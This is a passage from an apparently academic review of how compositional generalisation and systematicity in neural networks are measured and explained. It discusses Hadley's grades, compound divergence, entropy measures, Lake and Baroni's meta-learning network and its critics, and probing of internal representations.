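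This is nearly right. The 2% is about 418 commands, and the probability that a particular simple command never comes first in a joined command is about 1.6%, so one or two of the 102 are probably missing from that position. But Hadley's definition concerns words, and a random sample of this size is very unlikely to leave out a word.

Vegner and colleagues grade one SCAN test as strong, apart from its lack of recursion. In this test, the network sees "jump" only by itself during training. The grade assumes that "jump" has a different position in "jump twice" from when it appears by itself. They also cite Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues, who argue that a network can do well on SCAN through simple modelling tricks. A network may therefore pass a strong test without having the ability the grade is meant to identify.

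One PCFG SET test uses pairs of operations that never occurred together in training, although each operation occurred separately. Vegner and colleagues think this probably tests weak systematicity. The training and test sets have the same limits on length and depth, so most operations have probably occurred in most of the relevant positions during training. Hadley's definition requires every operation to have occurred in every relevant position, which only a count could establish.

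They grade every kind of test in COGS as strong. This clearly fits sentences in which "hedgehog", a subject in training, becomes an object. It fits two other kinds less well:

- After training on "The cobra helped the dog", the network must interpret "The cobra froze". "Cobra" is the subject of both sentences, so only its semantic role is new.
- After training on "Noah ate the cake on the plate", the network must interpret "The cake on the table burned". A noun phrase containing "on" has never been a subject before, but "cake" may have been a subject by itself, and "table" may have followed "on" in an object.

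The sentence about the burning cake may have no grade. Its structure is new, so it doesn't test weak systematicity under the 1992 wording. A test of strong systematicity requires a word in a new position, and the sentence may not contain one.

The grades also don't predict how difficult a test is. *COGS* (2020), which introduced Kim and Linzen's test set of the same name, reports that three models generalised significantly better when each test word had 100 training examples instead of one. The test has the same grade in both cases, because "hedgehog", for example, is never an object in training. Vegner and colleagues add that the same models did much better on new structures with a revised version of COGS, which changes how the logical formulae are written but not what they mean.

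### Compound divergence

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, replaced grades with two numbers. They call the basic parts of sentences atoms and the combinations of those parts compounds. In a good test, the atoms are about equally frequent in the training and test sets, while the compounds are as different as possible. If *p*ₖ is the share of item *k* in the training set and *q*ₖ is its share in the test set, then

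atom divergence = 1 − Σ *p*ₖ<sup>0.5</sup> *q*ₖ<sup>0.5</sup>

compound divergence = 1 − Σ *p*ₖ<sup>0.1</sup> *q*ₖ<sup>0.9</sup>

Both are 0 when the two sets have the same distribution and 1 when they have nothing in common.

Suppose the test sentences are "John loves Sue" and "Pat loves Mary". The table gives the divergences for two possible training corpora, with words as the atoms and two different choices of compound.

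| Training corpus | Atoms: words | Compounds: whole sentences | Compounds: words in positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary; Pat loves Sue | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mary loves John; Sue loves Pat | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

Every test word appeared in the same position in the first corpus, so Hadley would call this a test of weak systematicity. With the second corpus, all four names are in new positions, which makes it a test of strong systematicity. If the compounds are whole sentences, compound divergence is 1 for both corpora, so it doesn't distinguish the two grades. If a compound is a word in a position, such as "Mary" as object, divergence is 0 for the first corpus and 0.67 for the second, where only "loves", a third of the words, keeps its position.

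With an exponent of 0.1, even a few occurrences in training lower the divergence considerably. If we extend the first corpus to 20 sentences, with nine copies of each original sentence and one copy of each test sentence, the divergence for whole sentences falls from 1 to 0.21. With an exponent of 0.5 it would be 0.68. Keysers and colleagues chose 0.1 because they thought it mattered more whether a compound occurs in training at all than whether its frequencies in training and test match exactly.

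They applied the method to SCAN and to CFQ, a new set of 239,357 questions about films, people and companies. A network has to translate each question into a database query. The researchers generated the questions from 443 rules, which served as the atoms. The compounds were groups of rules used together to produce a question. An algorithm assigned questions to the training and test sets one at a time to make compound divergence high while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. It reached a compound divergence of about 0.7 on both CFQ and SCAN.

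Keysers and colleagues trained an LSTM (a recurrent network), a Transformer (the design behind most modern language models) and a Universal Transformer (a variant of the Transformer) on these divisions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Network | CFQ, random division | CFQ, high divergence | SCAN, random division | SCAN, high divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 97.4 | 14.9 | 99.9 | 6.1 |
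| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

Across divisions of CFQ into training and test sets, compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in sentence length accounted for only 11–22%. But when the test queries were longer than any in training, the networks did worse than expected from the compound divergence. Keysers and colleagues attribute this to the extra length and a slightly higher atom divergence.

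The accuracies are now mainly of historical interest, since they come from networks from 2019 trained only on these sets. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that the relation between accuracy and compound divergence also held for networks designed to generalise compositionally.

### When greater divergence helps

Other researchers have used the formula with different atoms and compounds. *Subword Segmental Machine Translation* (2023) treats meaningful parts of words as atoms and whole words as compounds. *On Using Distribution-Based Compositionality Assessment to Evaluate Compositional Generalisation in Machine Translation* (2023) applies it to 300,000 sentences from the European Parliament, with about 8,000 types of atom and 400,000 types of compound.

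Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, found evidence against compound divergence as a general measure of difficulty. They measured type diversity, the number of ways a grammar can build a phrase of a given type. For example, "a cat" and "a cat on a mat" are both noun phrases, but the grammar builds them differently.

Moisio and colleagues used the COGS test in which phrases like "the cake on the table" appear as subjects for the first time. Transformers trained on the original corpus got 0% right. When the corpus also had phrases like "a man painting the spaceship" in both subject and object position, accuracy rose to 32%, although it varied widely between runs. When these phrases occurred only as subjects, accuracy was 0.2%. They conclude that a new kind of noun phrase helps if it occurs in both positions, because the network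 can then learn that the two positions accept the same phrases. Brakel and Frank had suggested a similar role for the animal nouns in their experiment.

Adding such phrases can also raise compound divergence. If the training and test sets have the same distribution of compounds, replacing half of the training compounds with kinds that never occur in the test set raises the divergence from 0 to 0.07, even if the greater variety helps the network. The findings are compatible if compound divergence predicts difficulty only within one set of sentences. Keysers and colleagues compared different ways of dividing the same questions, while Moisio and colleagues changed the language that the network learned from.

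### Measuring how familiar a position is

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, use a measure that is closer to Hadley's idea of a new position. Their networks apply a series of functions to a string of letters, such as sorting the letters and then keeping only the vowels. For each place in the series, the researchers compare how often each function occurs there in training (*p*) and in the test (*q*), by computing

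Σ *q*ₖ ln(*q*ₖ / *p*ₖ)

and then averaging over the places. The same formula can compare words in a grammatical position. Suppose "Mary" and "John" are the only objects in a language and are equally common as objects in the test. If "Mary" makes up 10% of the objects in training, the result is 0.51. At 1% it is 1.61, and if "Mary" is never an object in training, it is infinite. Hadley's strong test is therefore the extreme case of a quantity that also distinguishes between rare and common uses.

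Pruthi and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as this measure increased. They also found that a new series of functions can have the same effect as one seen in training, for example if it only adds a step that changes nothing. Networks trained only on final answers did well largely because of such equivalences, and their accuracy fell almost to zero when the researchers removed those equivalences.

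Pruthi and colleagues therefore propose that a test series should count as new only if it maps inputs to outputs in a new way. This criterion would also affect tests of semantic systematicity. "Mary is loved by John" may be a new sentence for a network that has already learned to produce the same meaning for "John loves Mary". Applying the criterion requires deciding when two items are equivalent. For one of their sets, they linked two series if their outputs matched on at least 1% of 1,000 inputs, a deliberately low threshold.

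### The entropy of the training corpus

Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, measured the variety of the training corpus, starting from Hadley's definitions. Their version of strong systematicity requires weak systematicity, success with embedded sentences that put familiar parts in new positions, and a training corpus that leaves out a significant fraction of the possible combinations of part and position.

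Hadley and Hayward's similar condition applies to words instead of combinations, which gives a different count. They restricted eight of their twelve names to one position, which affects two thirds of the names but leaves out only a third of the 24 combinations of name and position. Neither version of the condition specifies what fraction is significant.

Wold and colleagues relaxed the condition about new positions because the grammar of their modified version of SCAN gives each kind of word few positions, and they considered the original condition too restrictive given how much data networks need. Their commands all have two halves joined by "and" or "after". In training commands with "and", one verb, say "squat", occurs only in the second half. In the test, it is always in the first half. For "after", they swapped the halves. If positions are relative to the clause, "squat" is the verb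 of its own half in both training and test, so by Hadley's definition this would test only weak systematicity.

The researchers varied which verbs occurred in the second half in training. If *p*(*v*) is the share of verb *v* there, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log₂ *p*(*v*)

With eight verbs, *H* is 0 if the second half always contains "squat" and 3 if all eight verbs are equally common. At high entropy, the network learns that other verbs can occur in both halves, which is evidence that "squat" can too.

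They raised the entropy in two experiments. In the first, they gradually replaced "squat" in the second half with an even mixture of the other seven verbs. In the other, they added verbs to the second half one at a time, keeping all the included verbs equally common. They trained a recurrent network, a convolutional network (which processes short stretches of neighbouring words) and a Transformer, with five runs for each setting. In the first experiment, each network was trained on 6,000 commands and tested on 7,056.

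All three networks did poorly at an entropy of 1, improved as entropy increased, and generalised well at high entropy. The Transformer's accuracy was similar with 3,000 and 6,000 different training commands, so the improvement didn't simply come from more examples. The equivariant network by Gordon and colleagues, whose design treats all verbs alike, solved the task even at zero entropy.

But entropy alone doesn't determine accuracy. At an entropy of 2, the Transformer got nearly 100% right in the first experiment and only about 80% in the second. In the first experiment, "squat" makes up about 63% of the verbs in the second half at this level, and the other seven share the remaining 37%. In the second experiment, four verbs make up 25% each and the other four never occur in that half.

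Compound divergence distinguishes these two cases. The test commands use all eight verbs equally often in the second half, so raising the entropy also makes the training commands more like the test commands. If the compounds are verbs in the second half, their divergence at an entropy of 2 is 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.46 in the second. This fits the Transformer's results, but the other two networks gained more from the increase to an entropy of 2 in the second experiment than in the first.

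Wold and colleagues conclude from the poor results at low entropy that none of the three networks meets the third condition. The first experiment is weak evidence for this, because at every entropy above zero its corpus leaves out only one of the 16 combinations of verb and half ("squat" in the first half). Accuracy rose while the fraction left out stayed the same and only the rarity of the other combinations changed. The second experiment is more relevant, because its corpus leaves out seven of the 16 combinations at an entropy of 1 and five at an entropy of 2.

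### Choosing the parts

Each of these measures requires someone to divide the material into parts first.

| Measure | Parts | Combinations or positions |
|---|---|---|
| Compound divergence | Rules, words or parts of words | Groups of rules, phrases or whole words |
| Type diversity | Ways of building a phrase | Phrase types in a particular grammar |
| Pruthi and colleagues' measure | Functions | Places in a series |
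| Entropy | Verbs | Halves of a command |

Keysers and colleagues designed their grammar to have few rules, so that most of the variety in CFQ would come from combining them. A different grammar for the same questions would have different atoms and could give a different compound divergence. Moisio and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with "a cat on a mat". In their grammar, "on a mat" attaches to "cat" before the article is added, but in another well-known grammar it attaches to "a cat". This affects whether the phrase counts towards the diversity of nouns or of noun phrases. They count both together, which is reasonable because in their corpora such nouns occur only inside noun phrases.

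The choice of test sentences may matter more than the choice of measure. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) compares six kinds of model on 18 tests from four datasets. Although all the tests were supposed to measure compositional generalisation, they ranked the models differently. Rankings from two tests were generally more similar when the tests' sentences came from the same source than when the tests were based on the same idea of compositionality. A precise number can therefore describe one corpus accurately without measuring an ability that carries over to others.

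### When nobody knows what the model has read

Researchers often can't list the positions each word occupied in a large language model's training data, because they don't have that data. Vegner and colleagues therefore suggest that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to models that researchers train themselves.

Access to the training data would solve only part of the problem. Under Hadley's definition, a position is familiar for a noun if the noun has occurred there even once, and in a corpus of a trillion words almost every ordinary noun will have been both a subject and an object. Sentences with ordinary nouns in those positions could then test only weak systematicity. The COGS training set keeps "hedgehog" out of object position, but if a model has been pretrained on much of the web, its data will include sentences about people finding or feeding hedgehogs.

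Replacing such words with new ones gives the experimenter some control. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* reports that this drastically lowered the scores of models pretrained on large corpora, while the scores of models without pretraining did not fall. This suggests that the higher scores depended partly on previous exposure to the words. Pretrained models may also have more trouble with unfamiliar words in any position. An experimenter can check this by testing each new word both in the position it occupied in training and in a new one.

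Researchers can also try to estimate a model's exposure to the combinations in a test. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues studied CLIP models, which match images with descriptions. They first made a set of examples with known exposure and found that accuracy fell as more of the combinations were new. For existing tests, they measured overlap with COCO, a public collection of captioned images, as a substitute for the real training data. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely COCO matches that data, because a combination absent from COCO may still have occurred in training.

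Experiments that control only the examples given for a particular task can't establish what a model saw in earlier training. *CompoST* (2025) tested language models on translating questions into queries over structured data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best score in the main experiments was 0.45 on an easy test set and 0.09 on a hard one, which differed more from the examples the researchers supplied. We can't tell from these scores which combinations in the test sets the models had already seen before the experiment.

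*Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) proposes estimating compositionality without separate training and test sets. The researchers have a model write rules for converting strings into grids, then measure how compositional the rules are. This method needs no training corpus, but the model could write compositional rules and still produce its answers in some other way.

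### Frank's test on natural text

Frank proposed giving up levels of systematicity. He thought models should learn from ordinary language and then understand more of it, as people do, without an experimenter deciding which generalisations ought to follow from the corpus. He also thought defenders of symbol systems should have to show that their models generalise better in practice.

Frank compared the network he had trained on the British National Corpus with a probabilistic phrase-structure grammar. Both learned from the same sentences, which contain 7.6 million words and punctuation marks. The grammar also received a tree for each sentence from an existing parser and learned the probability of each of its rules.

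The test consisted of 361 sentences from three novels. Frank measured how much probability each model gave to the word that came next, so he did not need to know every grammatical continuation. He also made ungrammatical versions by swapping two randomly chosen words, and repeated this up to nine times. One swap turned "on the way out" into "on the out way". A good model should give high probabilities to the words of the original sentences and low probabilities to those of the scrambled ones.

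The grammar did slightly better than the network on the original sentences, and its predictions worsened more when the words were out of order. By both standards it was somewhat more systematic, but the difference was small. The two models' predictions were very strongly correlated, and the correlation was still about 0.9 for heavily scrambled sentences.

In related studies, the network's predictions matched human reading times, and a brain response to words recorded by scalp electrodes, better than the grammar's did. Frank concluded that the network was the more accurate model of human language processing despite being slightly less systematic. He argued that if symbol systems are necessarily systematic, the network must be at least almost systematic too, because it behaves so much like the grammar.

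The correlation is only weak evidence for this. Common words are easier to predict than rare ones, so two models can agree closely just by learning how common each word is. The correlation of about 0.9 on heavily scrambled sentences suggests that much of the agreement had little to do with sentence structure. The average score could also hide failures on words in new positions. Every test word came from the network's vocabulary of frequent words, so most had probably occurred in similar positions in training, and failing on the few that hadn't would hardly change the average.

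Frank recognised that his test couldn't measure how systematic either model was, because there was no agreed standard for natural text. His comparison is useful for deciding which model better predicts ordinary language and human reading, but it doesn't show whether either model can interpret "Pat loves Mary" after training on sentences where "Mary" appears only as a subject.

Frank's materials would allow a more direct test. An experimenter could use the trees for the training sentences to find nouns that never occurred as objects, then compare the models on new sentences from novels or newspapers where those nouns are objects. The test sentences would still be natural, but the experimenter would have to choose them by syntactic position, which Frank had hoped to avoid.

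## Systematic behaviour and the explanation of systematicity

Frank's comparison and the numerical measures all describe what a network does after training. A network could get a perfect score on all of them and still leave open Fodor and Pylyshyn's question of why nobody understands "John loves Mary" without also understanding "Mary loves John". Aizawa (1997) made this objection to Hadley and Hayward in *Exhibiting versus Explaining Systematicity*. Their network had interpreted every test sentence correctly, but Aizawa rejected their conclusion that it provided a basis for explaining systematicity in sentence comprehension, at least for a limited range of syntax.

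### Four thoughts and a list

Aizawa (2020), in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, illustrates the difference with a mind that can have only four thoughts: John loves John, John loves Mary, Mary loves John, and Mary loves Mary. On one hypothesis, the mind builds these thoughts from symbols for John, Mary and loving. On a rival hypothesis, it has four symbols without parts, ◆, ♥, ♣ and ♠, one for each thought. The mind could have all four thoughts under either hypothesis.

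The hypotheses differ over what would happen if the mind lost a symbol. If a mind that builds its thoughts from parts lost its symbol for Mary, it would lose both the thought that John loves Mary and the thought that Mary loves John. A mind with four separate symbols could lose ♥ and keep ♣. Aizawa therefore reads Fodor and Pylyshyn's "intrinsic" connection as a counterfactual one, in which the mind would not have one ability if it did not have the other.

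Goodale and Mascarenhas make the same point about a whole population. They imagine a collection of minds whose language has exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of the four describes what each mind can say but doesn't explain why every mind has all four. Goodale and Mascarenhas hold that a theory must describe the sentences as made of parts to explain why the set is always complete, even if the minds store their language as a list.

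Counting the possible languages shows how much this description explains. A speaker who merely lists sentences could have any of the 15 non-empty sets of the four sentences aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A grammar with one category of names and the rule "name R name" allows only three of these sets: aRa alone, bRb alone, or all four sentences. It rules out a speaker who has aRb but lacks bRa. If the grammar has separate categories for the names before and after R, each category can contain *a*, *b* or both, so nine sets are possible, including aRb alone. If each sentence can have its own rule, all 15 are possible. Structured sentences therefore exclude such gaps only if both positions use the same category.

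Goodale and Mascarenhas admit that rigged symbol systems are possible. Their example uses a three-place relation, as in "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". If the rules allow only Ann in the first position and only Bill or Claire in the other two, the system can represent that sentence but not "Bill introduced Ann to Claire". They dismiss such systems by appealing to simplicity, a kind of appeal that Aizawa traces to Chomsky's early work. Chomsky allowed that a list could serve as a grammar if sentences had a maximum length, but thought such a grammar would be too complex to be of much use or interest.

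Aizawa also distinguishes two ways in which one ability can depend on another. In the first, what a learner can do later depends on what the learner has already heard. For example, a learner who already uses "loves" and then hears "John likes Mary" may soon be able to produce "Mary likes John" and other sentences with "likes". Hadley's grades measure only this kind of dependence. In the second kind, which is the one Fodor and Pylyshyn have in mind, two abilities depend on each other at a single time. Even an exact definition of strong systematicity would specify only which sentences a network must handle after training on a given corpus, not whether damage to one of the resulting abilities would also damage another.

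Hadley and Hayward's network does better than a list by this standard. Removing its node for MARY would leave it unable to represent either "Pat loves Mary" or "Mary loves Pat". But the network has separate binding nodes for Mary as agent and as patient. Removing only the patient node would leave it able to represent "Mary loves Pat" but not "Pat loves Mary". The experimenters provided both binding nodes, but connectionist networks in general don't require them to.

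### Does systematicity follow from an architecture by natural law?

Fodor and McLaughlin held that it is a law of nature, or "nomically necessary", that anyone who can think aRb can think bRa. In their view, a good theory of the mind's architecture must make this unavoidable. In *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*, Hadley (1996) examined whether classical systems, which process structured symbols, meet this requirement any better than networks do.

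For classical systems, Fodor and McLaughlin relied on the 1988 argument that any mind able to form the symbol for aRb already has all the parts of the symbol for bRa. They granted that Smolensky could wire a network to represent aRb if and only if it could represent bRa, but nothing in the architecture favoured that wiring. He could just as well wire a network to represent aRb if and only if it could represent something unrelated, such as *The Last of the Mohicans*.

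Hadley's reply has three steps.

1. Having the parts is not enough. A mind that contains the symbols for John, loving and Mary in one order also needs some procedure that can put them in another order.
2. If a classical theorist may assume a suitable procedure, a connectionist may assume suitable weights. Networks by Chalmers, Phillips and others show that a single set of weights can process systematically related representations.
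3. Either mechanism might have evolved by natural selection, and no known law forces a brain to have one or the other. Once either is in place, however, it causes the system to behave systematically.

Hadley concluded that classical systems pass the test only in a sense in which some networks also pass it. He did not go as far as Smolensky, who charged that classical theorists simply assume systematicity. Natural-language processing programs already contained procedures that recombine symbols, so Hadley thought it was easy to guess what kind of mechanism Fodor and his colleagues had in mind, even if they had not described it.

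Hadley also doubted the alleged law. The linguist David Ingram had told him that children pass through stages that correspond fairly closely to Hadley's grades of systematicity. If young children are only partly systematic in language, a law covering every mind needs either an exception for them or evidence that their thoughts are more systematic than their speech. Hadley noted that Fodor and Pylyshyn refer in one place to grammatically competent people, but suggest elsewhere that children never lack the necessary architecture.

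A related dispute concerned whether the parts of a vector can cause anything. In a RAAM, the vector for "dogs chase cats" does not contain copies of the vectors for the three words, so Fodor and McLaughlin held that the words could have no effect on later processing. Hadley answered that the word vectors affect it indirectly, because they determine the numbers in the sentence's vector, and these numbers determine what the network does next. This is a good reply to the claim that only physically present parts can be causes, but it doesn't show why a network should have weights that use those numbers systematically.

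*Kenneth Aizawa, The Systematicity Arguments, Studies in Brain and Mind* (Phillips, 2007) reviews the book in which Aizawa developed his own standard for explaining systematicity. Phillips illustrates the standard with an imaginary theory on which networks with an even number of units are systematic and those with an odd number are not. A theorist could fit the facts by adding that all minds have an even number of units, but the theory would not explain systematicity unless there were an independent reason for this addition. Aizawa judged that connectionist and classical theories both depend on such additions, so neither explains systematicity. Hadley also thought the two sides were in a similar position, but he held that both could explain it.

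In *Explaining Systematicity*, Hadley (1997) defended the network he had built with Hayward by arguing that many accepted scientific explanations could not meet Aizawa's standard. Phillips raises a similar doubt. Aizawa concedes that philosophers cannot define a good explanation in general, so he argues from historical cases such as the replacement of Earth-centred astronomy. But scientists also explain things in other ways, such as by describing what water is made of to explain why it freezes.

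Much of this disagreement comes from confusing how one network behaves systematically with why all minds do. Hadley and Hayward can explain why their network interprets "Pat loves Mary" after training on sentences where Mary is only a subject, because they can trace the activity from node to node. Hadley is right that this is a real explanation. But Fodor and Pylyshyn made a claim about all minds, and describing one network's mechanism doesn't explain why no minds have a different one, just as explaining how a heart pumps blood doesn't explain why all mammals have hearts.

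### Lake and Baroni's training on many grammars

The dispute revived when Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, claimed to have successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They trained a standard transformer with a method they called meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). The network learned from a long series of tasks, each with its own small, randomly generated grammar, rather than from a single language.

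In each task, the network receives one long input containing a query and some study examples that pair made-up words with coloured circles. "Dax" might mean a red circle, "fep" a blue one, and "dax blicket" three red circles. The correct answer to the query "fep blicket" would then be three blue circles. "Blicket" may have a different meaning in the next task, so the network cannot succeed by memorising word meanings. Lake and Baroni adjusted the network's weights during training on such tasks and froze them for the test, where the network had to work out the meanings in each new task from the examples in its input alone.

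Lake and Baroni gave 25 people the same kind of test, with 14 study examples and 10 queries. The test language had words for colours and three words that acted like functions. Goodale and Mascarenhas call these three "after", which swaps what is on either side of it, "thrice", which repeats a colour three times, and "surround", which puts one colour on both sides of another. One colour word appeared only by itself in the study examples, but the queries combined it with the function words.

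| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers longer than any in the study examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that treated every word as a colour | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The figures for the network come from sampling its answers according to their probabilities. When Lake and Baroni took the most probable answer each time, the most successful run got everything right. The network also tended to do worse on the queries that people found hard, which is less surprising given that Lake and Baroni had included typical human mistakes among the target answers in training, at about the rate people made them. A symbolic model that combined the correct grammar with human-like mistakes predicted people's answers about as well as the network did. The network had a clearer advantage in a different test, where people guessed the meanings of words without any examples.

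The network's grade on Hadley's scale depends on what counts as its training corpus. If the corpus is only the 14 study examples, the word that appeared only by itself is in a new position in the queries, much like "jump" in SCAN. If the corpus includes all the earlier training tasks, only the assignment of meanings is new, because the network had almost certainly encountered the same word in all those positions with other meanings. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that the test's words and sentences all came from the same distribution as the training tasks.

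### Three levels of failure

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) observes that Lake and Baroni relied on behavioural tests instead of examining the structure of what their network had learned, and reports that the network failed on several examples. Goodale and Mascarenhas object that Lake and Baroni never show how their training guarantees or explains systematic behaviour. They also argue that the network's behaviour is not systematic, and sort its failures into three levels. They tested a version that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers, because it generalised best.

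At the first level, they kept the test grammar and study examples and changed only the query. They generated 100 queries and ran each with every possible assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 queries correctly under every assignment, 24 under some, and 25 under none. One query it often got wrong had the form "red surround blue after blue thrice", where blue is the colour whose word appeared only by itself. The correct answer is blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. Yet under the same assignments it could answer "blue surround blue after blue thrice".

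The second level concerns the network's sensitivity to irrelevant details. Its accuracy on the query about red and blue varied with which colour word appeared only by itself.

| Colour of the isolated word | Accuracy, fixed order of examples | Accuracy, shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 56% | 60% |
| Green | 62% | 73% |
| Pink | 38% | 67% |
| Purple | 50% | 69% |
| Red | 54% | 76% |
| Yellow | 16% | 41% |

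The network gave the intended answer for 46% of the 4,320 assignments with the fixed order and 64% with the shuffled order. These figures rise only to 70% and 86% when Goodale and Mascarenhas also accept a different reading of the query, in which "surround" applies to everything after it.

At the third level, they changed the rules of the language. In Lake and Baroni's training tasks, every function word produced between two and eight circles. Goodale and Mascarenhas replaced "thrice" with words for other numbers of repetitions. The network could not learn to produce nine circles of a colour, or just one, which only requires leaving the colour as it is. With these rules, it could not even copy answers from its study examples. They also trained new networks on different mixtures of rules. A network trained without rules of length four could not reliably use one, although its training included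 shorter and longer rules.

Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, trained their own copy of the transformer and found a similar pattern. The network answered 95.2% of 2,000 new queries correctly. But of the 200 grammars behind those queries, 178 used a combination of three rule forms that had already occurred together in training, and only one contained an entirely new form. Accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5% as the queries grew from two words to eight, all within the lengths used in training. The network sometimes applied each of two rules correctly but failed when a query required both in succession.

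These experiments help separate failures to apply a rule from simpler limits on output. Willkomm and colleagues found that once their network had correctly produced the first eight circles of a longer answer, it stopped with probability at least 0.98. The earlier network probably failed to repeat a colour nine times for the same reason, whether or not it had identified the rule. But this doesn't explain why it couldn't repeat a colour once, since it could produce a single circle as the meaning of "dax". Willkomm and colleagues' transformer also scored 0% on new rules that simply returned one of their arguments.

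Lake and Baroni reported that the network from their best run could infer rules absent from its training. Willkomm and colleagues found that the network could handle new pairings of familiar rule components, but not certain changes to a single property of a rule. Both claims can be true if the new rules Lake and Baroni tried were close enough to familiar ones.

Lake privately suggested to Goodale and Mascarenhas that they shuffle the study examples, in case the fixed order had caused the errors. Shuffling improved accuracy, as the table shows, but the large differences between colours remained. Goodale and Mascarenhas also consider the defence that a model of people need only be as systematic as people are in practice. They reply that the version they tested was meant to represent competence without human lapses, and that Fodor and Pylyshyn never asked for an imitation of human behaviour.

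Goodale and Mascarenhas have not tested people on the new queries, and they acknowledge that people might behave like the network, though they strongly suspect otherwise. Since people got about a fifth of Lake and Baroni's original queries wrong, the errors at the first two levels are hard to interpret without a human comparison. The failures with rules of length one and four are more damaging, because it is hard to believe that someone could learn to repeat a colour three or five times but not four.

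All these tests used one type of small network and one training method, not current large language models. Goodale and Mascarenhas compare the method with the way language models learn a task from examples in a prompt, and they mention that GPT-4 scored 58% on Lake and Baroni's task. That figure dates from 2023 and is weak evidence of how later models would perform.

### What a look inside could settle

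Vegner and colleagues distinguish behavioural systematicity, which concerns how a system performs on a task, from representational systematicity, which concerns its internal states. They compare this to the distinction between performance and competence. A system with systematic representations may still make mistakes because of noise or limited computation, and a system without them may succeed by a shortcut.

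Their example of a shortcut is a task in which an animal sees two matching shapes and has to choose another matching pair over a pair that differs. Researchers took success as evidence that the animal understood the relation "same". Later experiments showed that some animals were responding to the amount of variety in the display rather than reasoning about relations.

Vegner and colleagues describe three cases that researchers need to keep apart:

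- A system behaves systematically on a task that it could also have solved by other means. Its success is no evidence about its representations.
- A system behaves systematically on a task that really requires systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer that it has systematic representations, but researchers still have to examine its internals to be sure.
- A system fails a task that really requires systematicity. It may lack systematic representations, or it may have them and be unable to use them, for example because a later component gets in the way.

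Lake and Baroni's original result seems to belong to the first case, since Willkomm and colleagues showed that the network could do well by recombining familiar forms. The failures that Goodale and Mascarenhas found are consistent with both possibilities in the third case.

Vegner and colleagues add that a system in the second case would overcome Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge if it turned out to have no systematic representations. Such a system would refute the claim that systematic behaviour requires structured representations, but by Aizawa's standard its systematic behaviour would still need explaining. If another network of the same design could just as easily have turned out unsystematic, the design would not explain why minds are always systematic.

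The most common way to look inside a network is probing, in which researchers train a separate, usually simple model to read some property from the network's activity. Success shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. Vegner and colleagues cite work in which probes recovered properties irrelevant to the task, including some that varied at random in the data. They also describe a transformer that Kobayashi and colleagues trained on problems with several hidden variables. A probe could recover the variables from the transformer's activity, yet the transformer failed on problems outside its training range. It succeeded once the researchers added another network that received the decoded variables directly, which suggests that the original transformer had the information but could not use it.

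Researchers learn more by changing a network's internal activity and observing the effect. Todd and colleagues extracted vectors that made a language model carry out a particular function, and these vectors had predictable effects in other contexts. Feng and Steinhardt found vectors that large language models use to bind entities together. This is a possible mechanism for systematicity, but Vegner and colleagues note that the verbs in the experiment didn't allow subject and object to be swapped, so the experiment didn't test whether a model that represents aRb also represents bRa.

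A direct test would use a network that interprets both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Researchers would find the activity that represents Mary in one sentence, alter it so that it represents Pat, and check whether the same alteration works in the other sentence. If it does, the abilities to interpret the two sentences share a part, and damaging that part should impair both. Aizawa describes this kind of dependence, which Hadley's tests do not measure. If each sentence needs its own alteration, the network may have something like the separate "Mary-agent" and "Mary-patient" features that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised.

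Even if the result were positive and researchers agreed on every measurement, they could still disagree about whether the network implements a symbol system or is an alternative to one. Fodor and Pylyshyn could take a reusable part representing Mary as evidence of a symbol, while Hadley could point out that the part need not be physically present in the way they require.

It also would not show why the network has that organisation. Willkomm and colleagues reserve their highest level of evidence for recovering an explicit grammar from a network's internal computations, which they did not attempt. If researchers did recover one, and found a single category of names for both subjects and objects, they would know why that network has no gap at "Mary loves John". To find out whether other networks of the same design would have such gaps, they would have to train many more, with different starting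 weights and examples, and look inside those as well.
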